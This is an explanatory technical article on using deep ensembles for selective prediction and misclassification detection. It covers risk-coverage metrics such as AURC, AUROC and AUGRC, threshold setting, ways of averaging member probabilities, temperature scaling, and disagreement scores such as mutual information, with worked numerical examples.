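# Deep ensembles for selective prediction and error detection

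## Deciding which predictions to withhold

A deep ensemble combines the outputs of several neural networks trained separately on the same task. The combined output can be used for selective prediction, in which a model withholds its answer on some inputs so that the answers it does give are more reliable. For example, a system that screens medical images might clear the easy slides and refer the rest to a pathologist. A closely related task, error detection (also called misclassification detection or failure detection), is to score predictions so that wrong ones can be distinguished from right ones. Selective prediction is older than deep learning; C. K. Chow studied rejection in character recognition in 1957. It also doesn't require an ensemble, since a single network supplies a score that many more elaborate methods have failed to improve on.

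### Scores and thresholds

A classifier takes an input, say a photograph, and computes one raw number $z_k$ for each of $K$ classes. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to one,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}},$$

and the class with the largest $p_k$ is the prediction. A confidence score is a further number attached to that prediction, where higher means more trustworthy. The simplest choice is the largest $p_k$ itself, the maximum softmax probability.

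Later work has largely kept the notation of Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. A selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$. The classifier $f$ predicts a class, and the selection function $g(x)$ equals 1 when the confidence score reaches a threshold $\tau$ and 0 when it does not. The system answers only where $g(x) = 1$. Coverage $\phi$ is the share of inputs on which it answers, and selective risk $R$ is the error rate on those inputs:

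$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\phi},$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

The table lists ten invented predictions from most to least confident. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk with the threshold set at that row's score.

| Rank | Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
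| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.96 | wrong | 30% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 0.93 | right | 40% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 50% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 0.85 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.78 | right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 25.0% |
| 9 | 0.61 | right | 90% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.52 | wrong | 100% | 30.0% |

With a threshold of 0.70, the system answers eight times and makes two errors, so its selective risk is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.78 removes one error and lowers the risk to 14.3%. Raising it further increases the risk at first, because the system withholds correct answers but still gives the confident wrong answer at rank 3. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

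### Setting the threshold on held-out data

Choosing a threshold requires labelled examples that the network has not trained on. The basic method is to sort this validation set by score and pick the threshold that meets a practical requirement, such as rejecting at most 20% of cases or leaving at most 5% errors among the accepted predictions. An error rate measured on a sample is only an estimate. In the table, the threshold of 0.78 accepts seven predictions with one error, but a true error rate as high as 45% would still produce at most one error in seven predictions one time in ten.

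Geifman and El-Yaniv build this uncertainty into the choice. The user names a target risk $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$ of missing it. The algorithm sorts the $m$ held-out examples by score and runs a binary search over thresholds. At each candidate it counts the accepted examples $n$ and the errors $e$ among them, then solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}$$

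for $b$, which serves as an upper bound on the true selective risk. (The division on the right pays for having tried several thresholds.) If $b$ lies below the target, the search lowers the threshold and accepts more inputs; otherwise it raises it.

They tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was right 93.5% of the time. They used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it, with $\delta$ at 0.001. With a target error of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of the check images, with a measured error of 0.92%. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0%, with a measured error of 4.86%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the same method to identifying molecules from mass spectra. *Learn then Test* (2021) sets thresholds within a more general framework for controlling risk, also using an exact binomial bound,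 and demonstrates the framework on the ImageNet photographs.

All of these guarantees assume that future inputs resemble the held-out ones. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) ran the binary-search algorithm on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, with a target risk of 15%. The guarantees held almost exactly on clean test images but began to fail on artificially corrupted ones, starting with the guarantees that had the loosest $\delta$. Such corruption is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

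### Two routes to lower selective risk

A deployed system runs at one threshold, but researchers comparing methods usually want a single figure for the whole curve. The most common is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses a discrete form, the mean of the selective risks at every coverage, which is 0.187 for the ten predictions. Other papers use the trapezoidal rule or multiply the result by 1,000, so AURC values from different papers are comparable only if they follow the same convention.

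The usual alternative is the error-detection AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Seven correct and three wrong predictions form 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The correct prediction has the higher score in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.714. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5.

Here is the original system next to three variations on it. AUGRC, in the last column, is a newer measure explained below.

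| System | Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | Selective risk at 80% coverage | AURC | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 8, 10 | 70% | 25.0% | 0.187 | 0.714 | 0.105 |
| One error fewer | 3, 10 | 80% | 12.5% | 0.153 | 0.625 | 0.080 |
| Errors ranked lower | 7, 9, 10 | 70% | 12.5% | 0.079 | 0.952 | 0.055 |
| One very confident error | 2, 9, 10 | 70% | 12.5% | 0.224 | 0.714 | 0.105 |

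At 80% coverage, selective risk halves in both the second and third rows, but for different reasons. In the second row, the classifier gets the eighth prediction right and the scores are unchanged. In the third row, the classifier makes as many mistakes as before, but they have lower scores, so all but one fall below the threshold and are withheld. Jaeger and colleagues describe the first as preventing failures and the second as detecting them, and argue that both serve the same purpose, because users want to avoid wrong answers that nobody flags.

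AURC falls when a method classifies better or when it orders its errors better, and does not show which happened. Ensembles can do both, because pooling several networks changes the predicted classes as well as the scores. One attempted remedy, excess AURC, subtracts the AURC that a perfect ordering of the same errors would give. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier studies have shown that excess AURC still varies with accuracy.

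### Why AUROC cannot rank different models

AUROC has the opposite defect, in that it does not account for how many errors there are. The system with one fewer error is better than the original on any reasonable view, because it gives the same scores and one more correct answer, but its AUROC is 0.625 rather than 0.714. The corrected error ranked low by score, so the remaining errors are, on average, harder to catch.

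*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2020) argues that AUROCs for error detection are not comparable across models, because each model makes different errors and so poses a different detection problem. Jaeger and colleagues found an example in ConfidNet, an add-on network that learns to predict the probability of the true class. They reproduced its inventors' finding that it had a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages repeated passes through one network with random units switched off. But dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better AURC (times 1,000, where lower is better), with 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100 and a narrower 5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10.

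Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, defend AUROC against the criticism that it simply rewards inaccurate models. Across the 523 ImageNet classifiers they tested, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC was fourth in accuracy. This is evidence against a systematic bias towards weak models, but it does not help with choosing between two particular models. If anything, a correlation near zero is a reason to always report accuracy alongside AUROC.

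### AUGRC, a proposed repair

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure for the field. Two years later, Traub and several of the same researchers argued that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident mistakes. When $N$ predictions are ranked from most to least confident, moving an error from rank $k$ to rank $k+1$ lowers AURC by $1/(kN)$. With ten predictions, moving an error from first to second lowers AURC by 0.1, but moving it from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011.

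The system in the last row of the table has the same accuracy and AUROC as the original and half its selective risk at 80% coverage. Its AURC is clearly worse, though, because the mistake at rank 2 produces a selective risk of 50% at 20% coverage.

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs rather than the number of accepted inputs. At a threshold of 0.70, the original system has a generalized risk of 2/10 and a selective risk of 2/8. The area under the generalized risk curve, AUGRC, is the rate of undetected errors averaged over all coverages. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives the finite-sample calculation, in which an error at rank $k$ (counting from one) adds $(N - k + \tfrac{1}{2})/N^2$. Moving an error down one rank therefore lowers AUGRC by $1/N^2$, whatever its starting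 rank.

AUGRC also has an exact relation to the simpler quantities:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \cdot \text{acc} \cdot (1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2.$$

The second term is the AURC that would remain if the score ordered the errors perfectly, and the first is the increase caused by imperfect ordering. For the original system, the ordering term is 0.060 and the accuracy term is 0.045. Making one fewer error cuts only the accuracy term, to 0.020, and ranking the errors lower cuts only the ordering term, to 0.010. The formula therefore separates two kinds of improvement that AURC combines into one number.

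The choice of measure changes conclusions on real data too. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and the top three differed between AURC and AUGRC on five of them. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the system with lower accuracy and lower AUROC had the better AURC. The other system's AURC was worse because of a handful of confident failures, out of 446 in all, on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

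That is good evidence against reading much into small AURC differences. AURC may still be the right measure for some users, since someone who plans to accept only the most confident tenth of predictions has good reason to care about mistakes there. AUGRC adds nothing to AUROC when two scores come from the same classifier. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that accuracy is then equal, so AUGRC orders the scores exactly as AUROC does.

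### Two neighbouring problems

Scores are calibrated if they match the observed accuracy, so that predictions with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Selective prediction depends only on the order of the scores. The ten predictions above average 0.82 in confidence but are only 70% accurate, yet shrinking every score and the threshold in proportion would change none of the figures above. Selective prediction can also improve while calibration gets worse. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) averaged two networks, which lowered AURC from 0.0045 to 0.0022 with no significant change in accuracy but raised calibration error from 0.025 to 0.034. The study used only 917 images and two networks, so it is more useful as an example of the distinction than as an estimate of the effect's size.

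*Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter* (Ding, Cao and Luo, 2023) defines out-of-distribution detection as identifying inputs that belong to none of the classes the model was trained to recognize. Standard error detection instead identifies the model's mistakes on inputs from those classes.

### The baseline to beat

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability of a single ordinary network as the baseline for detecting both kinds of example. They warned that this probability is misleading on its own, since networks often give high probabilities to wrong answers, but it can still rank predictions well by how likely they are to be correct. Geifman and El-Yaniv found that on ImageNet, at 60% coverage, selecting predictions by maximum softmax probability gave an error rate of about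 10%, compared with more than 20% for a Monte Carlo dropout score.

Jaeger and colleagues compared the baseline with purpose-built confidence scores on corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. None of the published methods they tested beat it across all three. Specialised detectors did better only on some of the new-class tests. These results make the baseline a standard for judging deep ensembles, which the study did not test.

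Rounding can make a network's confidence less useful for deciding which predictions to withhold. When a network is very sure, the computer rounds many of its top probabilities to exactly 1, and the order among those predictions is lost. For a large vision model on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.859 at the usual 32-bit precision and 0.949 at 64-bit, with the same network and predictions.

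## Averaging the members' probabilities into one confidence score

Like a single network, an ensemble can use its largest class probability as its confidence score. It first averages its members' probabilities for each class, then takes the largest average. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the version of this method that later work usually follows.

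### The recipe

Each network in the ensemble is a member, and $M$ is the number of members, with a recommended default of 5. The steps are:

1. Choose a loss function that is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule grades predicted probabilities against the actual outcome, and it is proper if no prediction does better on average than the true probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, qualifies. If 70% of the images with a certain look show cats, a network minimises its cross-entropy on them by giving cats a probability of 0.7.
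2. Give each member its own random starting weights and its own random order of training examples.
3. Train every member on the full training set. The usual alternative is bagging, which gives each member a random sample drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and bagging made results worse in the authors' experiments.
4. Optionally, add adversarial training. For each input $x$ with label $y$, this creates a second input $x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x, y))$, a small step in a direction likely to raise the loss, and trains on both. The default $\epsilon$ is 1% of the input's range.
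5. Average the members' probabilities with equal weights.

The members do not interact during training, so they can train in parallel. *Why M Heads are Better than One*, a 2015 study of deep-network ensembles, reports that training members together on a single loss computed from their averaged probabilities gave worse performance than using separate losses. It attributes this to less stable gradients.

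Equal weights suit members that share an architecture. In *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, Wu and Gales (2021) combined four architectures on CIFAR-100 and chose the weights by maximum likelihood. LeNet, which classified only 49% of images correctly, received a weight of 0.02, and the most accurate architecture received 0.49.

For regression, each member outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and trains to maximise the likelihood of the observed values under a normal distribution. The ensemble's mean $\mu_*$ is the average of the members' means, and its variance is

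$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2,$$

which adds the spread of the members' means to their average variance. A common shortcut trains networks on squared error alone and uses only the spread. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this with five networks that predicted the release years of songs, the 80% prediction intervals contained only 20% of the true values.

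### What was new in it

Researchers were already averaging neural networks to improve accuracy, including in the ImageNet and Kaggle competitions. *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) describes unweighted averaging as the most common way to combine them. The finding about bagging also had a precedent in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, which focused on accuracy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues claimed novelty for testing whether such ensembles give useful estimates of uncertainty, and for comparing them with approximate Bayesian methods such as Monte Carlo dropout.

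Reviewers for NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, mostly agreed with that description. One wrote that the techniques were well known but knew of nobody who had applied them to this problem. Another considered adversarial training the weakest part of the paper, and the results partly support that view. Adversarial training made no significant difference in regression. On photographs of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as members were added. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it helped at every ensemble size.

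Some later ensembles leave it out. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) uses five networks trained in the ordinary way with different random seeds as its ensemble baseline for selective prediction.

The ImageNet results also give some support to the default of five members. One network had an error rate of 22.2%, five had 19.1%, and ten had 18.7%, so five gave almost nine-tenths of the improvement that ten did.

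### Averaged confidence and similar scores

Write $p_k^{(m)}$ for the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$. Averaged confidence is

$$c_{\text{avg}}(x) = \max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}(x).$$

It is easy to confuse with the mean of the members' own confidences, which takes each member's maximum before averaging:

$$c_{\text{own}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_k^{(m)}(x).$$

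Averaging the members' probabilities for each class can give a different score from averaging their own confidences, meaning the probability each member gives to the class it chooses. The scores differ when members choose different classes. Suppose three members give class A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05, and the only other class is B. The ensemble answers A with an averaged probability of 0.63. But the third member gives B a probability of 0.95, so the mean of the members' own confidences is 0.93. On another input, all three members give A a probability of 0.70, and both scores are 0.70. A system that can answer only one of these inputs would answer the unanimous one if it used the averaged probability, and the disputed one if it used the mean of the members' own confidences.

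A theoretical reason to prefer averaged confidence is that it estimates the true probability of the class the classifier answers. *Soft Dice Confidence* (2024) shows that this probability is the best possible score for a fixed classifier when all errors are equally serious. By contrast, the mean of the members' own confidences includes the third member's 0.95 for B as support for the answer A.

Wu and Gales point out that the confidence of the averaged prediction cannot exceed the members' mean confidence, because no member gives any class more probability than its own top class. The two are equal when every member has the same top class, so the gap between them is a crude measure of disagreement.

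Papers do not always distinguish the two scores. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, which compares 18 methods on 44 datasets, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) define the ensemble's confidence score as the mean of the members' confidences. They credit this score to Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, whose paper averages the members' probabilities first and then takes the maximum. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* instead uses the entropy of the averaged probabilities, $-\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$, where lower means more confident. Entropy gives the same order as the maximum averaged probability when there are two classes, but may not when there are three. For example, averages of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 have a higher maximum than 0.55, 0.45 and 0, but also a higher entropy (0.95 against 0.69). Two results reported for a "deep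 ensemble" may therefore be based on different scores.

Another option is to average the members' logits, the raw outputs $z_k$, and then apply the softmax. This gives the same result as taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities and rescaling it to sum to one. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) treats such rules as generalized means of order $r$, where $r = 1$ gives ordinary averaging and the limit as $r \to 0$ gives the geometric mean.

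The table adds a third input to the two above. Its confidences are for A, except in the column for the members' own confidences.

| Members' probabilities for A | Averaged confidence | Mean of members' own confidences | Confidence from averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.999, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

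Each method ranks the three inputs differently. Averaging logits scores the last input highest, although two of the three members favour B, because a probability of 0.999 corresponds to a very large logit. Averaging probabilities limits how much one member can contribute, since no probability can exceed 1.

Logit averaging can still be better in some settings. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) tested ensembles of two to eight members that used different kinds of input, such as sound or video. On the CREMA-D dataset, averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size, averaging probabilities gave the lowest, and calibrating each member before averaging probabilities came in between. One possible reason is that such different members vary in how overconfident they are. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) warns that overconfident members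 can dominate a simple average. But the CREMA-D results measure accuracy for very different members, so they provide little evidence about which score ranks errors better in an ensemble of identical architectures.

### The test of accuracy above a threshold

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to selective prediction. They trained networks with three hidden layers on MNIST, then tested them on a mixture of MNIST digits and NotMNIST, a set of letter images of the same size. Every prediction on a letter was wrong, because the networks could only answer with digits. The researchers discarded predictions with confidence below a threshold and plotted the accuracy of the rest as the threshold rose. They used Monte Carlo dropout for comparison.

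Dropout had low accuracy even at high thresholds, because it assigned high confidence to some of the letters. The deep ensembles were much more robust. The paper shows these results only as curves and reports neither coverage nor AURC.

The missing coverage makes the curves hard to interpret, because accuracy at a fixed threshold depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Multiplying the ten confidence scores in the earlier example by 0.8 leaves their ranking unchanged. But if the threshold stays at 0.70, the system answers five times instead of eight, and its accuracy rises from 75% to 80%. A method can therefore look better on this kind of plot just by being less confident.

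Other results in the paper suggest that this is not the whole explanation. As members were added, the entropy of the ensemble's predictions on letters rose much faster than dropout's, while both methods kept low entropy on digits. The ensemble was evidently separating letters from digits, not just lowering its confidence everywhere. But this is mainly evidence about out-of-distribution detection. One NIPS reviewer asked for experiments on whether the ensemble could detect its own misclassifications, and pointed to the single-network baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. *ASPEST* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) later cited the paper as showing that deep ensembles improve selective prediction, which is more than this experiment can establish.

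Another reviewer objected to comparing the methods at equal numbers of ensemble members and dropout passes, because training another network takes much more computation than running another pass. But the reviewer noted that the ensembles still appeared to perform better with fewer members than dropout had passes.

### Why temperature scaling should follow averaging

Averaging tends to lower confidence, which helps if the members are overconfident and hurts if they are not. The standard way to correct a network's calibration is temperature scaling, which divides its logits by a positive number $T$:

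$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 spreads probability more evenly across the classes, and one below 1 concentrates it on the top class. Practitioners choose $T$ on a validation set, usually by minimising cross-entropy, without changing the network's weights. With an ensemble, they can divide each member's logits by $T$ before averaging the probabilities, or average first and then divide the logarithms of the averaged probabilities by $T$ before applying the softmax.

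*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) compared the two on CIFAR-100. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

| System | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks, unscaled | 70.8% | 9.8 points |
| Average of the unscaled networks | 78.4% | 5.9 points |
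| Single networks, each scaled | 70.8% | 2.1 points |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2 points |
| Average of the unscaled networks, then scaled once | 78.4% | 3.4 points |

The unscaled networks were overconfident, so averaging improved their calibration. Scaling each network first fixed its overconfidence, but averaging then made the ensemble seriously underconfident. Scaling once, after averaging, avoided this problem.

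Wu and Gales argue that if an ensemble's members are calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than they are on average, the ensemble must be underconfident. Calibrated members have a mean confidence equal to their mean accuracy, and the ensemble's mean confidence cannot be higher than that. Here, the scaled members had a calibration error of 2.1 points, which means that their mean confidence was at most about 73%. Their ensemble, which was 78.4% accurate, therefore had to be underconfident by at least 5 points.

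For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery show how the shortfall depends on the differences between members. Let $Y$ be 1 or 0 according to the true class, and let $p$ be the predicted probability that $Y = 1$. They define

$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(Y - p)^2 - p(1 - p)\right],$$

which compares the actual squared error with the squared error that calibrated predictions would have. It is zero for a calibrated model and negative for an underconfident one. For an equally weighted average $\bar p$,

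$$\text{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \text{DC}(p^{(m)}) - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m,n} \mathbb{E}\left[(p^{(m)} - p^{(n)})^2\right].$$

If every member is calibrated, the first term is zero. The ensemble is then underconfident unless all its members make identical predictions, and it becomes more underconfident as their predictions differ more.

Adding members can make calibration worse. In a test on CIFAR-10, Rahaman and Thiery measured a calibration error of 7.3 points for one network, 12.4 for an ensemble of four and 13.9 for an ensemble of fifteen. Scaling after averaging kept the error near 3 points for all three ensemble sizes they tried. They also found that mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels, typically produces underconfident networks, and that averaging these networks increases the underconfidence.

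Scaling before averaging can avoid this penalty. Rahaman and Thiery applied one shared temperature to all the members and chose it to make the averaged prediction fit the validation data. This left the individual members slightly overconfident, and averaging cancelled the excess. It worked about as well as scaling at the end, a result that *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) confirms. Calibrating each member separately, however, does not guarantee that their average will be calibrated.

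Another advantage of scaling at the end is that it cannot change the ensemble's predicted class, whereas scaling beforehand can. If three members give A probabilities of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.30, the average is 0.52 and the ensemble predicts A. Scaling each member first, at a temperature of 0.5, lowers the average to 0.44, and the ensemble predicts B instead. Such changes seem to be rare in practice. Wu and Gales found that scaling before averaging changed accuracy on CIFAR-100 by at most 0.04 percentage points across four architectures.

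The benefit of scaling also varies. In Wu and Gales' tests, scaling after averaging cut the calibration error of a LeNet ensemble from 11.6 points to 2.2, but left that of a more accurate ensemble at 1.6. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) found inconsistent gains from scaling after averaging. On a dataset of crack paths, scaling before averaging did much worse than not scaling. The evidence for scaling after averaging rather than before is therefore stronger than the evidence that an ensemble always needs scaling.

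### When rescaling changes which inputs are rejected

Better calibration helps selective prediction only if it improves the order of the scores. With two classes, temperature scaling after averaging cannot change that order. The confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-d/T})$, where $d$ is the gap between the two logits and $T$ is the temperature, so a larger gap gives a higher confidence at every temperature. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that temperature scaling preserves order across inputs in the two-class case.

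*Knowing When to Answer* (2026) makes the same claim without restricting it to two classes, and concludes that temperature scaling has no effect on selective prediction. A four-class example in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) shows that this is not true in general.

| Image | Class probabilities at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 0.3$ | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 3$ |
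|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.594 | 0.450 | 0.328 |
| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.771 | 0.400 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.30, 0.38, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.575 | 0.380 | 0.299 |

At a temperature of 1, a system that must reject one image would reject C. At 3 it would reject B, and at 0.3 it would accept B before either of the others. At low temperatures, confidence depends mostly on how far the top class is ahead of the runner-up. Image B's top class has a clear lead, while the top two classes of image A are almost tied. At high temperatures, confidence depends on all the other classes too, and three of B's have substantial probability.

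Temperature scaling usually has little effect on selective prediction. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tested it on CIFAR-100 with three architectures. It consistently improved the calibration of single networks but left their excess AURC largely unchanged. An extreme temperature can have a larger effect. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), a temperature of about 15 lowered error-detection AUROC from 0.841 to 0.789. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports AURC both with and without scaling for this reason.

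Scaling each member before averaging can change the order in which inputs are rejected, even with two classes. On the disputed input from earlier, the three members give class A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05. On another input, all three give it 0.60. The averaged confidence is 0.63 for the disputed input and 0.60 for the unanimous one, so the unanimous one is rejected first. If each member is scaled at a temperature of 0.5 before averaging, the scores become 0.66 and 0.69, and the disputed input is rejected first. Averaging first and then scaling at the same temperature gives 0.75 and 0.69, which keeps the original order.

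## Disagreement among members as a rejection score

An averaged confidence of 0.60 can come from five members that all give the top class a probability of 0.60, or from three that are almost certain of that class and two that are almost certain of another. A disagreement score separates these cases, and a system can use it to withhold the predictions on which its members differ most. These scores often detect unfamiliar inputs well, but on their own they usually rank errors less well than scores based on the averaged probabilities.

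### Votes, variance and mutual information

The simplest measure counts votes. Each member votes for its top class, and vote disagreement is the share of members that do not vote for the winner:

$$d_{\text{vote}} = 1 - \frac{\max_k n_k}{M},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of votes for class $k$. This ignores how strongly each member prefers its class, and it takes very few values. With five members and two classes, it can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4. If the members vote unanimously on 90% of inputs, the score gives no guidance on which of those inputs to reject when a user wants a coverage of 80%.

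Variance uses the probabilities themselves. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, add up the variance of the members' probabilities over all the classes:

$$d_{\text{var}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(p_k^{(m)} - \bar p_k\right)^2,$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the averaged probability of class $k$.

Mutual information, the most common choice in this literature, is based on entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. It is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the members:

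$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\left(p^{(m)}\right).$$

Suppose we pick a member at random and draw a class label from its probabilities. The mutual information gets its name because it is the average amount of information the label gives about which member produced it. If all the members have the same probabilities, the label gives no information about this.

Mutual information also equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the members, a standard measure of how far several distributions lie from their average. To see this, replace the first $\bar p_k$ in $H(\bar p)$ with the average it stands for:

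$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k} p_k^{(m)} \log \bar p_k.$$

Subtracting the members' average entropy gives

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k} p_k^{(m)} \log \frac{p_k^{(m)}}{\bar p_k}.$$

The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of one member from the average. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so mutual information is zero only when all members give identical probabilities.

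### Data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty

Rearranging the definition splits the entropy of the averaged probabilities into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\left(p^{(m)}\right)}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{knowledge uncertainty}}.$$

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) uses the terms "data uncertainty" and "knowledge uncertainty". Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise or overlap between classes. For example, a handwritten digit may be so badly formed that nobody could say whether it is a 1 or a 7, and more training data would not help. Knowledge uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, comes from the model's lack of information about the kind of input it has received. The distinction matters when choosing which new examples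 to label, because labels are most useful where knowledge uncertainty is high.

Abe and colleagues show a similar decomposition for variance. If $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ replaces entropy as the measure of uncertainty, the ensemble's uncertainty equals the members' average uncertainty plus $d_{\text{var}}$.

These equations hold for any set of probabilities, but whether the labels are accurate depends on how the members behave. The members should agree on inputs like the training data, and they should agree that an ambiguous input is ambiguous. Their predictions should diverge as inputs become less familiar. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, warn that this behaviour is hard to guarantee in networks with tens of millions of parameters.

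### A coin toss that disagreement accepts

The table shows four inputs to a five-member ensemble with two classes, A and B. Entropies are in nats (natural logarithm), so the maximum for two classes is 0.693.

| Members' probabilities for A | Averaged confidence | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information | Variance | Vote disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 from all five | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
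| 0.99 from three, 0.01 from two | 0.60 | 0.674 | 0.056 | 0.618 | 0.461 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 from all five | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 from three, 0.49 from two | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.4 |

(The zero for votes in the top row assumes that all five members break the tie in the same way.)

In the top row, every member gives each of the two classes a probability of 50%. If these probabilities are right, any answer will be wrong half the time. Total entropy is at its maximum, so a system that uses it would reject this input before the one in the second row. Mutual information is zero, so a system that uses disagreement alone would accept the first input and reject the second. It also could not rank the third input above the first, even though all five members give A a probability of 99% in the third row.

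Disagreement does add information in the second row, where total entropy is almost as high as for the coin toss and only mutual information shows that the members confidently reached opposite conclusions. Votes can overstate disagreement. In the bottom row, the vote is as divided as in the second row, although the members' probabilities are nearly identical.

Disagreement can therefore detect inputs on which separate training runs lead to different predictions. It cannot detect ambiguity when all the members give similarly uncertain predictions, or a mistake that they all make with similar confidence. If the true class in the third row is B, every score in the table misses the error. Averaged confidence and total entropy also miss such shared mistakes, but they do detect the ambiguity in the coin-toss case.

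### Total uncertainty is better at finding errors

A classifier can make mistakes because of noise or a lack of knowledge, so a score that reflects both should rank errors better than one that reflects only a lack of knowledge. Most experiments support this prediction.

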